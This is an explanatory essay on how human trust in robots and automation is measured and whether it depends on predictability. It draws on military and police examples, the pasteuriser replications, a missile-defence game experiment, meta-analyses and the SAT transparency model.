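Researchers can record what people do with the machine instead of asking them about trust. This doesn't interrupt the task, and it captures every decision rather than a summary at the end. But the same behaviour can have several causes. The table pairs the usual interpretation of each behaviour, as Kohn and colleagues describe it, with another possible explanation.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
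|---|---|---|
| Checks the robot's work | Low trust | Has little else to do |
| Takes over from the robot | Low trust | Can see a problem the robot cannot |
| Leaves the robot alone | High trust | Is too busy to step in |
| Follows its recommendation | High trust | Has no time to consider alternatives |
| Hands it a task unprompted | High trust | Finds that task hard to do by hand |

In Olsen and Wood's maze experiments, for instance, one reason people stepped in early was that they saw a dead end ahead. Response time is also ambiguous. Taking a long time to accept a machine's advice suggests distrust, but a slow response to an alarm can mean that someone trusted the machine so much that they had stopped paying attention.

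Eye tracking can show how often a person looks at the machine without requiring them to press anything. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures, but advise against relying mainly on sweating or heart-rate variability, which also change with stress and workload.

### High trust without use

A person can sincerely report high trust in a robot and still not use it. In an older model that Kohn and colleagues describe, people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Suppose one drone pilot rates the autopilot at 80 out of 100 and their own flying at 90, while another rates the autopilot at 60 and their own flying at 50. The model predicts that the first pilot will fly by hand and the second will use the autopilot, even though the first trusts it more. People may also not use a robot because setting it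 up takes more effort than it saves, or because a supervisor forbids it.

A US Army study of 17 trained aviators found no link between trust and use of automation (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). The aviators handled four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and communicating. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a prompt appeared. The automation was 70% accurate in some trials and 90% accurate in others. Before the trials, the aviators reported their general tendency to trust technology, and after each five-minute trial they filled in Jian's checklist.

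Neither score predicted how much the aviators used the automation. The task mattered much more. They handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 cases, but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was higher. Using the automation improved their task scores, yet they used it about as much at 70% accuracy as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap". With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, and mistakes on the computer task put nobody in danger.

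### Do the measures agree?

Broader evidence also suggests that reported trust and behaviour are only loosely related. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* likewise cites some studies that found a strong relationship and others that found large differences.

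A low correlation between trust and use across people is compatible with Lee and See's claim that trust guides reliance. The most trusting officer in a unit is not necessarily the one who uses the robot most, but an officer may still use it less after losing trust in it. The low correlation does make it risky to predict what someone will do from a questionnaire score, and much of the research has little other data. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of studies on machines that people find unsettlingly human, 46 studies used only self-reports and seven also recorded behaviour.

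Kohn and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure together, as does *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. In a military or police trial, that would mean asking people how much they trust a particular function, recording when they check or override the robot, and noting how busy they are. Researchers would also need to measure how well the robot performed in the same conditions to tell whether people's trust was calibrated. For example, a platoon's rating of six out of seven for its drone might be accurate on a clear day but dangerously high in fog.

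## What is predictability, and why is trust said to depend on it?

If a platoon's drone works well on clear days and badly in fog, the platoon can still adjust its trust to the weather, as long as someone in the platoon knows that fog is the problem. The platoon has to be able to predict when the drone will fail, and it can't do that from the drone's overall success rate alone.

Holland Michel writes in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. Predictability means doing what people expect, and understandability means having reasons that people can grasp. A robot can have either one without the other. An officer who has worked with a search robot for a year may know that it walks into glass doors, but not that the beam of its laser range finder passes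 through the glass. An engineer may know exactly how the same robot weighs distance against noise when it chooses a route, and still be unable to say which corridor it will take tonight, because she doesn't know which one will be noisy.

Engineers have traditionally judged machines and weapons by their reliability, as Wallach notes in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). Reliability is an average over many attempts, so a team in the middle of a job can't tell from it how the next attempt will go.

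### Two robots with the same number of misses

Suppose two robots each search an office building after a fire and report 100 rooms empty. Each has missed a person in ten of those rooms, so on this job they are equally reliable. The first robot's misses were all in the ten rooms that had filled with smoke, and the officers know that smoke blinds its camera, so they recheck only those ten. The second robot's misses follow no pattern, so the officers have to recheck all 100. At three minutes a room, rechecking takes half an hour for the first robot and five hours for the second. If the officers with the second robot had time for only ten rooms and picked them at random, they would find, on average, one of the ten people.

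If the smoke had spread to sixty rooms, the first robot would have missed people in many more rooms and been a poor search robot, but the officers would still have known which rooms to search themselves.

The first robot has an advantage over the second only if the officers know about the smoke. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe predictability as neither static nor universally measurable, because it varies with who uses a system and where they use it. The advantage also depends on failures being fairly common. If the second robot missed one person in 10,000 rooms, most teams would accept the risk and stop rechecking, and they would be right to prefer it to the first.

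The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes two senses of predictability in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing the process by which a system works, and in the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of using it. A landmine can be both reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, because it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. Some loitering weapons, which are a cross between a missile and a drone, raise the same problem. They may attack only one type of radar signal and do so every time, yet the user does not know which radar they will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

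A soldier walking beside an armed robot needs broad predictability because she has to know where it will fire. Narrow predictability is close to understandability, and it helps most when conditions change. Officers who know why smoke defeats their robot's camera will also expect trouble from the steam of a burst pipe, while officers who know only that the robot fails in smoke will have no warning. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons policy, argues more generally in a podcast that people lose predictability when they do not understand a system well enough.

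### Where unpredictability comes from

A robot that is predictable in one environment may not be in another. The ICRC gives this as one reason why an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, since the air is generally a simpler environment than a street. Testing helps, but nobody can test every situation, or even work out what share of a robot's possible responses the tests have covered. Announcing a later report by Holland Michel, UNIDIR warned that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

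Machine learning can also make a robot hard to predict. A learned system follows patterns it extracted from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote, and its users often cannot tell how it reached a conclusion from a camera image. The examples may be incomplete, of poor quality, false, or unlike what the robot meets in the field. A robot that learned to recognise people from pictures of adults standing in daylight might miss a child curled up under a desk.

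However, the US National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* points out that systems built on statistics are frequently less brittle, or less prone to sudden breakdown, than those built only on rules. The ICRC notes that even software with fixed rules becomes hard to predict once it is complex and its surroundings vary. A police force that replaces an old rule-based person detector with a learned one may therefore miss fewer people but find it harder to say where the misses will occur.

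If a system finishes learning before delivery, the team at least works with the same software every day. A robot that keeps learning during use can change between Monday's search and Friday's, so what the team learned about it on Monday may no longer be true.

Robots that are predictable individually can still be unpredictable as a group. If two robots meet in a corridor and each has a rule to move towards the wider side, they will keep blocking each other, although each is doing what its programmer intended. Spazian and colleagues describe such hidden interactions, both between systems and within a single system, and warn that they can produce feedback loops. Backup measures can reduce the danger but can also make the system more complex.

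In war, an enemy will try to make robots fail. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the vision software in many self-driving vehicles read it as a speed limit sign. This requires no access to the vehicle's computer. Danks expects opponents to work hard to create such situations. Failure rates from friendly test grounds are therefore a poor guide to performance in war, because an enemy will exploit weaknesses it discovers, such as a robot's inability to see through smoke.

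The ICRC's main suggestion for reducing unpredictability is to limit the robot's task, its surroundings, the area it covers and the time it spends working alone. A sentry robot that patrols one fence for one night will meet fewer surprises than one that roams a town for a month. But it will be less useful, because armies want autonomous robots partly to send them into places nobody has seen yet.

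### The argument from teamwork

The National Academies chapter bases its requirements for machine teammates largely on a 2004 account of joint activity by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. They held that people who coordinate their actions need an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share.

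Suppose a squad has to cross an open street behind an armoured robot vehicle that shields the soldiers from a sniper. Under the agreement to cooperate, the vehicle must signal if it can't go on. Directability means that the squad leader can slow the vehicle down when someone falls, and that the vehicle can halt the soldiers with an alarm if it detects a mine. Common ground includes a shared understanding of small things, such as whether "the far side" means the kerb or the wall behind it.

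Predictability matters because people plan their actions around what they expect others to do. A soldier in a doorway who is using a robotic vehicle as cover decides when to step out by judging where it will be two seconds later. If she can't predict that, she can't time her move well, however thick the armour is. She could wait until the vehicle is moving and run to catch up, but she would then cross part of the street without cover. The vehicle also has to predict her actions, or it may reverse into soldiers bunched up behind it.

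According to the National Academies, common ground is perhaps the most important basis for this foresight. It includes what teammates know about each other's training and working habits. People's performance also tends to decline gradually under strain, which gives their colleagues time to notice and help. Automated systems have tended to fail suddenly, often without warning and when demand is highest. A robot could therefore be much harder to work with than a tired soldier, even if their average performance is the same.

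Klein and colleagues saw that making a machine more adaptable might make it less predictable. Suppose a search robot waits three seconds at each doorway, and an officer has learned to move up on the count of three. The robot's software detects that last week's operator was slow to study the video, and it lengthens the pause to six seconds. The change suits the operator, but the officer still moves on three and enters the room alone. The robot could avoid this by changing its behavior only between jobs and telling everyone first, but it would then adapt more slowly.

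The argument that close coordination needs predictability is strong, but it does not apply equally to every job. A robot that maps an empty building by itself can take any route without disrupting anyone's plans. Directability can also make up for some unpredictability, because a squad leader who can stop the vehicle instantly needs to know less about what it will do next.

Even if coordination depends on predictability, it doesn't follow that trust does too. Soldiers may be able to predict when an enemy gun will fire because it fires every ten minutes, but they don't trust it. Being able to predict a robot's behaviour helps a person decide whether to depend on it, and sometimes they will decide not to. Whether people actually trust predictable machines more has to be tested by experiment.

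### Knowing what and knowing why

Heather Roff and David Danks connect predictability to trust more directly. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no route to the kind of trust that an autonomous weapon would require. Besides attacking targets without human intervention, the weapons they mean respond to changes in the situation and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. Their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, set the argument out roughly as follows:

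1. Soldiers trust equipment because they know *what* it will do. This is enough for equipment, but it works only in known conditions.
2. Soldiers trust comrades because they know *why* they act. They need this deeper trust because battle produces situations that no training covered.
3. An autonomous weapon can do new things even in familiar conditions, so soldiers cannot be sure what it will do.
4. It has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it does anything.
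5. Therefore, more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for the weapons likely to appear in the near future.

Trust in equipment depends on more than predictability. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that US service members' trust in working with AI rests on its technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Through oversight, a soldier can know that someone answerable has checked a machine, but not what it will do next. Balis and O'Neill likewise argue that to secure trust in AI, armies have to look at their own organisation, culture and leadership as well as fix its data and make it interpretable. A good inspection system could therefore support some trust even in a weapon whose behaviour soldiers find hard to predict. But the inspectors would still need some way to predict that behaviour, so the problem would partly move from the soldiers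 to them.

The claim about comrades also needs qualification, because soldiers often go into action with strangers from other units whose values they barely know. They rely on a stranger's uniform, rank and drills to predict most of what he will do. Motives matter more in situations the drills don't cover. For example, a soldier who has never seen the medic in a flooded tunnel can still guess that he will try to reach the wounded.

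Knowing why someone acts is also a way to predict what they will do, and it can work even in new situations. Danks makes a similar point about machines in the interview with Increment, saying that it is hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation without understanding what it prioritises. If so, trust in equipment and trust in comrades both depend on prediction, although the predictions are made in different ways. Trust in comrades may also involve more than prediction, since a predictably cruel sergeant does not earn moral trust by being consistent.

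Some uncertainties about what an autonomous weapon will do are much more serious than others. Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it does not know how it will move through the room or what it will treat as hostile. Most soldiers could accept not knowing whether the robot will go left or right around a table, but few would follow it into the room without knowing whom it might shoot.

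When the ICRC surveyed existing autonomous weapons in 2019, it found that they generally used fairly simple software, attacked objects such as incoming missiles, and worked within tight limits of place and time. Users could foresee much of what these weapons would do. Roff and Danks's definition excludes most of them, so their claim is close to true by definition for the weapons it covers. The claim has less bearing on whether an army has to build a weapon with that much freedom.

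Forbidding a weapon to learn in the field would not solve the problem, because a weapon whose software never changes could still come up with a plan that nobody expected. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card made with Britain's defence research laboratory, presents Roff and Danks's argument as a contrast between systems that follow predefined rules and systems that learn and change. But their own slides treat planning and learning as separate kinds of autonomy.

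The last premise, about reasons, is true of human reasons but leaves out priorities. Designers can build a drone to stay inside its area first, avoid civilians second and reach its target third, and a soldier who knows that order has something like a "why" for its behaviour. But a learned system may not follow the priorities its designers intended, and its explanations may not reveal the mismatch. Wood argues that AI systems that explain themselves can be just as opaque as those that don't, and that explanations users judge to be wrong may damage trust more than no explanation would.

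Autonomy can also make a robot easier to predict. A drone that corrects for gusts of wind by itself makes many small adjustments that no person approves, but its pilot can predict its position far better than if it drifted. Roff and Danks's conclusion is therefore more convincing if it applies only to autonomy over aims and targets. They themselves limit it to the way armies now train and buy equipment, and suggest three changes, all of which may be necessary: specialist handlers, training in which the weapon joins the whole unit, and a development process that leaves everyone understanding the weapon and its uses. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly concludes that unpredictability affects how, when and where armies may use such weapons but does not justify a blanket verdict on them.

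### Handlers and dogs

Handlers trust military dogs even though they can't inspect the dogs' reasons and the dogs sometimes act against orders. Wood argues that people who work with opaque AI systems should start from this relationship and think of themselves as handlers instead of users. On this view, trust comes mainly from familiarity. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

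Wood's handler would start work while the system was still in training, learning about its data, watching it make mistakes, and trying to trick or break it. In the field, officers could order the handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would decide whether using it was safe and lawful, and would have to stop any strike that was unsafe or unlawful. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. The handler would also be responsible for what the system did, as a dog handler is for a dog.

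Wood makes this argument in reply to the demand that soldiers know why a machine acts, but keeps the demand that they be able to predict what it will do. Wood expects a handler to know which situations are likely to make the machine err, and assumes that any weapon in use is predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects. In the example of the burning office building, a good handler would be an officer who had discovered the problem with smoke months earlier by filling a training house with it. Pet owners can tell when something is off with their animals but are not always good at predicting what the animals will do, so Wood concedes that a handler needs some technical knowledge as well as familiarity with the machine.

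The comparison with dogs breaks down in several places, most of which Wood points out:

- A network can spread one fault to many machines at once, whereas one dog's mistake stays with that dog.
- Dogs err through fear or frenzy. Machines err through programming mistakes, jamming, or training data that is bad or that an enemy has poisoned, so a handler has to watch for different signs.
- A dog's mistake usually belongs to a particular occasion, while a machine's may point to a larger flaw that will come back.
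- A dog can be sincere towards its handler. It is unclear how a machine could be, even if its makers program it to give the right cues.

Close familiarity can also make a handler reluctant to lose the robot. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. If handlers bond with robots as they do with dogs, armies lose part of the reason for sending robots into danger. Wood suggests letting the handler get to know one AI program that runs in replaceable bodies, so that the program survives if an explosion destroys the body.

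That suggestion would not help with software updates, which seem a harder problem for the analogy. A dog changes slowly and its handler sees it happen, but an update could change a robot's habits overnight without changing its appearance. Robots running identical software do have an advantage over dogs, because what a handler learns about one robot should mostly hold for the next fifty. This would help a person directing a swarm, who could never get to know fifty dogs.

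Wood describes the approach as a sketch and does not test whether a handler's gut feelings about a robot are as good as those about a dog. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years and can tell a lot from a dog's ears and posture, but a tracked vehicle may give no visible sign that it is about to make a mistake.

### Predictable to friends and to enemies

Predictable behavior can be fatal in a fight because an enemy can exploit it. If a robot pauses for three seconds in every doorway, the officers behind it can time their movements by the pause, but so can a gunman in the room. Some unpredictability therefore seems useful, and armies have long told soldiers to avoid regular patrol routes.

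A robot can be predictable in its aims and limits while varying its movements. For example, guards at an ammunition depot with six gates might know that their patrol robot will visit every gate once an hour, stay inside the fence, and stop when they press a button. The order changes at random each hour, with 720 possibilities. A guard who needs to know the next gate can check a tablet, which an intruder doesn't have. How well someone can predict a robot depends on what they know, and a team can share information with its members that it keeps from an enemy.

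Limits on a robot's behavior still reveal information that an enemy can use. An intruder who sees the robot leave the north gate ten minutes into the hour knows that it won't be back for at least fifty minutes. An occasional extra visit would fix this without confusing the guards much. Other limits are harder to disguise. If an enemy learns that a robot never fires near civilians, he can stay close to them, and if it stops whenever someone steps in front of it, he can stop it that way. Armies have the same problem with the rules they give human soldiers, but they keep those rules even though an enemy might exploit them.

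Varied movement also makes the robot harder for nearby teammates to predict. An officer standing beside a door needs to know exactly how the robot will come through it, but movement that makes the robot's goal obvious to her may make it obvious to an enemy too. A sensible compromise is probably to vary the route between rooms and keep the last few metres near a teammate the same every time.

Failures that the team cannot foresee are still unwelcome, because an enemy may learn to predict them. An intruder in the office building who knows about the first robot's trouble with smoke can hide in a smoky room, and the robot will miss him. But the officers know about the smoke too, so they will recheck that room. The second robot seems harder to exploit, because an intruder cannot count on it to miss him in any particular room. Yet its misses may look random only because nobody on the team has found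 the cause. Danks thinks that there will always be some way to trick such a system, and an enemy has a strong reason to look for it. If the enemy finds the cause first, he will be able to predict the robot's failures while the officers still cannot.

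## Do experiments show that predictability produces trust?

An influential theory of trust in machines began with research on couples. In 1985 the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues proposed that trust between partners develops in three stages. People first trust a partner because the partner acts predictably. They then form a view of the partner's character, which Rempel's group called dependability. Finally, they have faith that the partner will still care for them in situations the couple has never faced. Lee (2020) recounts in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that Bonnie Muir applied this sequence to machines in 1994.

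If Muir was right, all later trust in a robot would develop from its predictability. An officer would first notice that a search robot stops at every doorway, then come to regard it as dependable, and eventually send it into a kind of building it has never searched.

### The pasteuriser experiments

Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory with a simulated milk pasteurising plant and published the results in 1996. The operators had to heat the milk enough to make it safe without burning it. They controlled the heating by hand, but could either set the pump themselves or leave it on automatic. The pump's flow was sometimes exactly right, sometimes off by a constant amount and sometimes off by a random amount. Its display could also be accurate or wrong in either of these ways. The operators were six male engineering students, according to Lee's comparison of the studies.

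The operators rated the pump on several questions. These are the ones that matter for Muir's theory, in the version Lee later used:

| Term | What the operators rated |
|---|---|
| Predictability | How far they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | How far they could count on the pump to do its job |
| Faith | How far the pump would cope with other states of the system in future |
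| Overall trust | How far they trusted the pump |

Muir and Moray then used regression to find which of the first three ratings best accounted for differences in overall trust. They expected predictability to come first, but found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor at the start, then dependability, and predictability only at the end. This may be because newcomers have no record to judge a machine by, so they must rely on a general expectation that it will cope.

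Predictability may still be important early on, because regression picks out only the ratings that vary along with trust. If all six operators had found the pump highly predictable, predictability could not have explained why some trusted it more than others. But their trust might still have collapsed if the pump had become erratic.

The faults give more direct evidence, because Muir and Moray did make the pump erratic. Operators trusted an exact pump most, a pump with a constant error less, and a pump with random errors least. Their trust in the three kinds of display followed the same order. This fits the idea that predictability supports trust, because people can learn to expect a constant error. But even a constant error reduced trust. Muir and Moray concluded that trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was, and that any sign of incompetence lowered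 trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

### Two replications

Lee reprogrammed the plant at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and ran the experiment twice, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. The analyses excluded students who crashed the plant, leaving nine in the first and ten in the second. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating explained, with the first replication before the slash and the second after it.

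| When the students answered | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% / 31% | 90% / 86% | 45% / 16% |
| After the first training session | 83% / 14% | 92% / 71% | 69% / 22% |
| After the last training session | 42% / 46% | 86% / 24% | 26% / 72% |
| After running the fault-free plant | 69% / 0% | 90% / 81% | 52% / 13% |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point except the end of training in the second replication, when faith was. Lee also found in a driving simulator that dependability contributed most to drivers' trust in a partly automated car. So the results supported neither Muir's original order nor the reverse. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the published version of the first replication as "failed".

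Dependability may have predicted trust so well in large part because of how the question was worded. Asking how far you can count on a pump is almost the same as asking how far you trust it, and people tend to answer similar questions similarly. In the first replication, ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely related at two of the four points that the regression could not separate their effects properly. When Lee left dependability out, predictability and faith together accounted for 84% and 76% of the differences in trust at those points.

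The samples of six, nine and ten people are too small to establish any of these sequences firmly. The students also left the pump on automatic for about 12% of the time in the original experiment, but 64% in the first replication and 27% in the second. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, and that students who found the plant difficult may have relied on the automatic pump because they lacked confidence in themselves.

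The faults had weaker effects in the replications than in the 1996 study. In the first replication, trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display, 79 with a constant display error and 75 with random display errors. Lee reports that only the difference between the accurate display and the random errors was significant. In the second replication, trust was also lower with random display errors than with an accurate display. Faults in the pump itself made no clear difference to overall trust in either replication.

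In the first replication, average trust was about 80 for an accurate pump, 76 for one with a constant error and 80 for one with random errors. Trust was slightly lower with the predictable fault than with the unpredictable one, though the difference could easily be chance. But Lee had set the constant error at 10%, while the random errors were typically only about 2%. Three of the 12 students did not notice any errors, and the others could not say how the pump errors differed from the display errors. A fair test of predictability needs predictable and unpredictable faults that are equally harmful.

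### An experiment with matched agents

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) attempted this with a video game in which players defended cities from falling missiles. A software agent aimed the gun, but the player could take over the aiming at any time, and only the player could fire. Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played three 90-second rounds with each of five agents. The rounds got harder as they went on.

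One agent aimed perfectly. The other four formed a good pair, which hit about 70% of the missiles when playing alone, and a poor pair, which hit about 30%. All four had random errors in their aim, and the poor pair's errors were larger. One agent in each pair also consistently aimed to one side of the target, for example above and to the right, which made its errors more predictable. When playing alone, the two agents in each pair did not differ significantly in score.

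| | Good, predictable | Good, unpredictable | Poor, predictable | Poor, unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 11) | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Missiles destroyed with the player | 82% | 72% | 60% | 58% |
| Time the player spent aiming, per round | 5.3 s | 10.6 s | 24.2 s | 27.7 s |
| Mental workload (higher is worse) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 |

(One passage of the article swaps the good and poor pairs. The table follows the article's results, in which players did better with the good pair.)

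In the good pair, players trusted the predictable agent more, destroyed more missiles with it, spent half as long correcting it and found the work less demanding. In the poor pair, predictability reduced workload slightly but made no difference to trust. Players destroyed 64% of the missiles without an agent and fewer with either poor agent, so they may have rated both too low for a difference to show. The poor predictable agent also scattered its shots widely, so knowing which way it tended to miss probably helped players less in predicting the next shot.

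The experiment roughly separated predictability from performance for the agents alone, although failing to find a significant difference between two agents is weaker evidence than showing that they are equally good. It did not separate the two for the teams. Players rated their trust at the end of each round, by which time they had usually destroyed more missiles with the good predictable agent than with the good unpredictable one. Players who trusted whichever agent they scored higher with would have given the same ratings.

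The experiment therefore supports the claim that predictability can produce trust, but doesn't show how. Players may have trusted the agent because they could foresee its errors, or because foreseeing the errors helped them win. The difference would matter in a job where knowing a robot's habits doesn't improve the result, because predictability might not increase trust there. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing ratings after rounds in which the teams' scores were equal.

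The group's 2020 conference paper, *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues), describes the same design under the same ethics approval number, so the two papers almost certainly report one experiment rather than two.

### Inferring trust from the controls

Daronnat and colleagues also tried to estimate how much players trusted an agent without asking them. The best single indicator was how long a player spent aiming by hand, which correlated with the trust rating at −0.80. Workload correlated with it at −0.73, and the share of missiles destroyed at 0.61.

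These links are much stronger than the low average correlation Patton and Wickens found between trust and dependence across people, probably because the data pool agents ranging from nearly useless to perfect. Almost everybody distrusted the poor agents and took over from them, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The high correlation therefore doesn't mean that aiming time could be used to tell which of two players trusted the same agent more.

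A regression that combined aiming time, scores, difficulty, workload, age and gender accounted for about 91% of the variation in trust ratings. In the same table, though, aiming time alone accounts for only 8%, which is hard to reconcile with its correlation of −0.80 with trust. The regression results need checking before anyone uses them to build a robot that monitors its operator's trust.

### What the meta-analyses measure

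Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, cover far more people but provide less evidence about predictability. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and could use 10 of them to estimate correlations and 11 to estimate experimental effects.

A robot's performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, while attributes such as its personality or human likeness had a correlation of only 0.03. In the experiments, performance had a fairly large effect on trust, 0.71 standard deviations, but only two studies measured it. Attributes had an effect of 0.47, based on eight studies. The paper lists "predictability" among its search terms but reports no separate effect for it. Its examples of performance are reliability, false alarms and failure rate.

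*Evolving Trust in Robots*, published in 2021, extended this work. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reproduces its main results:

| What the studies varied or measured | Correlation with trust | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 66 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.45 | 24 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 12 |
| Person's characteristics | 0.22 | 19 |
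| Team factors | 0.27 | 8 |
| Task factors | 0.17 | 13 |

Kalluri puts the total at 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The second number is the sum of the rows, so some studies may appear in more than one row.

Kalluri lists predictability as an attribute, along with transparency and human-like features. Predictability may therefore have contributed to the correlation of 0.45, but we can't determine how much from an average over such different things. The figure for performance may also include some of the influence of predictability. If an experimenter makes a perfect robot fail at random in three rooms out of ten, the robot becomes both less reliable and harder to predict. If people then trust it less, the change counts as an effect of performance in the meta-analysis.

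*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorted 21 studies by what people stood to lose. In eight studies, people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was. In four, the robot asked for personal information; in five, people played games with money at stake; and in the other four, they were close to a large, heavy robot. The eight studies of robot performance were the most likely to show increases in trust.

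McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers should improve performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. That uncertainty is close to a lack of predictability, but the analysis did not test whether reducing it would raise trust. The model that treated each group separately gave a significant result, but the model that examined how the groups related to one another did not. There is some evidence that performance matters, but little that it matters more than the other three groups.

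### Simulated people

Kalluri used the 2021 figures to build and check a computer simulation of human–robot teams. Each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which goes up when a robot is seen to succeed and down when it fails. Other settings include how reliable, transparent and communicative the robots are. No setting represents predictability, so the simulation can't directly test whether predictability produces trust.

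Reliability had the largest effect on trust in the simulation, but Kalluri had written the rule that success raises trust. The result therefore shows that the program works as intended and adds no evidence about people. Kalluri also used the 2021 meta-analysis both to tune the rates at which trust rises and falls and to check the output. Even so, only four of the eight correlations fell within the expected range.

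Two of the scenarios show how much the results depend on the assumptions. Teams with robots set to 40% reliability ended with average trust of 73, while teams with robots set to 90% ended with 38. This happened because Kalluri had started the first teams at 70 and the second at 20, and about 33 simulated hours of work didn't close the gap. Real operators might learn much faster, since players in the missile game gave the good and poor agents very different ratings after a few minutes.

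A simulation like this can still help researchers work out what a set of assumptions implies, such as how long a team would take to recover from a bad start if trust rose at a given rate. They would then have to measure that rate in people.

### From students to soldiers and officers

The experiments most relevant to predictability used students, who were in no danger. Lee points out that operators of a simulated plant know they are safe and face no penalty for mistakes, and that this could change what their trust depends on. Lee contrasts this with a 2018 study by Balfe and colleagues, in which predictability was an important factor in professional railway operators' trust. Professionals who work with the same system every day have more reason to care about small irregularities and more chances to notice them.

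Results can also differ between technologies. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, studied trust in automation among young adults, older adults and people in the military, and warned that earlier findings may not carry over to consumer products. Findings from the missile video game may likewise not carry over to an armed vehicle, because the game's agent only moved a crosshair on a screen and could not fire or injure anyone.

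In at least one military case, soldiers rejected a robot whose movements they could not predict. Hancock and colleagues recount that the US military sent an armed ground robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007. The robot was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements and they did not trust it to act safely. This fits the theory, and the stakes were real. But a robot that malfunctions is unreliable as well as unpredictable, so here, as in many of the experiments, we cannot tell which of the two caused the distrust.

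The result most likely to carry over to soldiers and police is that people can work around an error they know about. That ability doesn't seem peculiar to students, and soldiers have long corrected their aim for rifles that shoot to one side. People probably also won't put much trust in a robot that performs very poorly, even if its errors are predictable. Few officers would trust a search robot that missed 70% of the people in a building, even if it usually missed the ones on the left.

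The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. In the missile game, players saw within seconds where each shot had gone, so they could learn an agent's habits in a few minutes. An officer whose robot reports forty empty rooms may find out only hours later, or never, that it missed someone. The robot's mistakes could follow a regular pattern that the officer has had no chance to learn.

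## How should robots and people tell each other what they are doing?

If a search robot told an officer right away which rooms it had trouble seeing into, she wouldn't have to wait hours to learn of its mistakes. Messages like this can make up for experience she lacks. But each message takes her attention off the corridor, so designers have to choose what the robot reports and how.

### What, why and what next

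*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, presents the SAT model, a guide to what a robot should report. The model draws on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people notice what is around them, work out what it means and project what will happen next. It has a level of information about the robot to match each of these.

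Suppose a robot is scouting ahead of an infantry squad and has to look at a bridge. It might send this:

| Level | What it covers | The robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the robot is doing and intends to do | "Leaving the mill. Taking the east track to the bridge." |
| 2 | Why, including what limits its choices | "The west track is shorter but crosses 200 metres of open ground." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Should arrive in 8 to 12 minutes. May get stuck at the ford." |

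The squad knows from the first line that the robot moving on the east track is theirs. The second lets the sergeant correct the robot, for example if she knows that another platoon already holds the open ground. She learns from the third when to start worrying. Levels 1 and 3 mostly help with predictability, and level 2 with understandability. Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels every time. When time is short, the planned action and its expected result may be enough.

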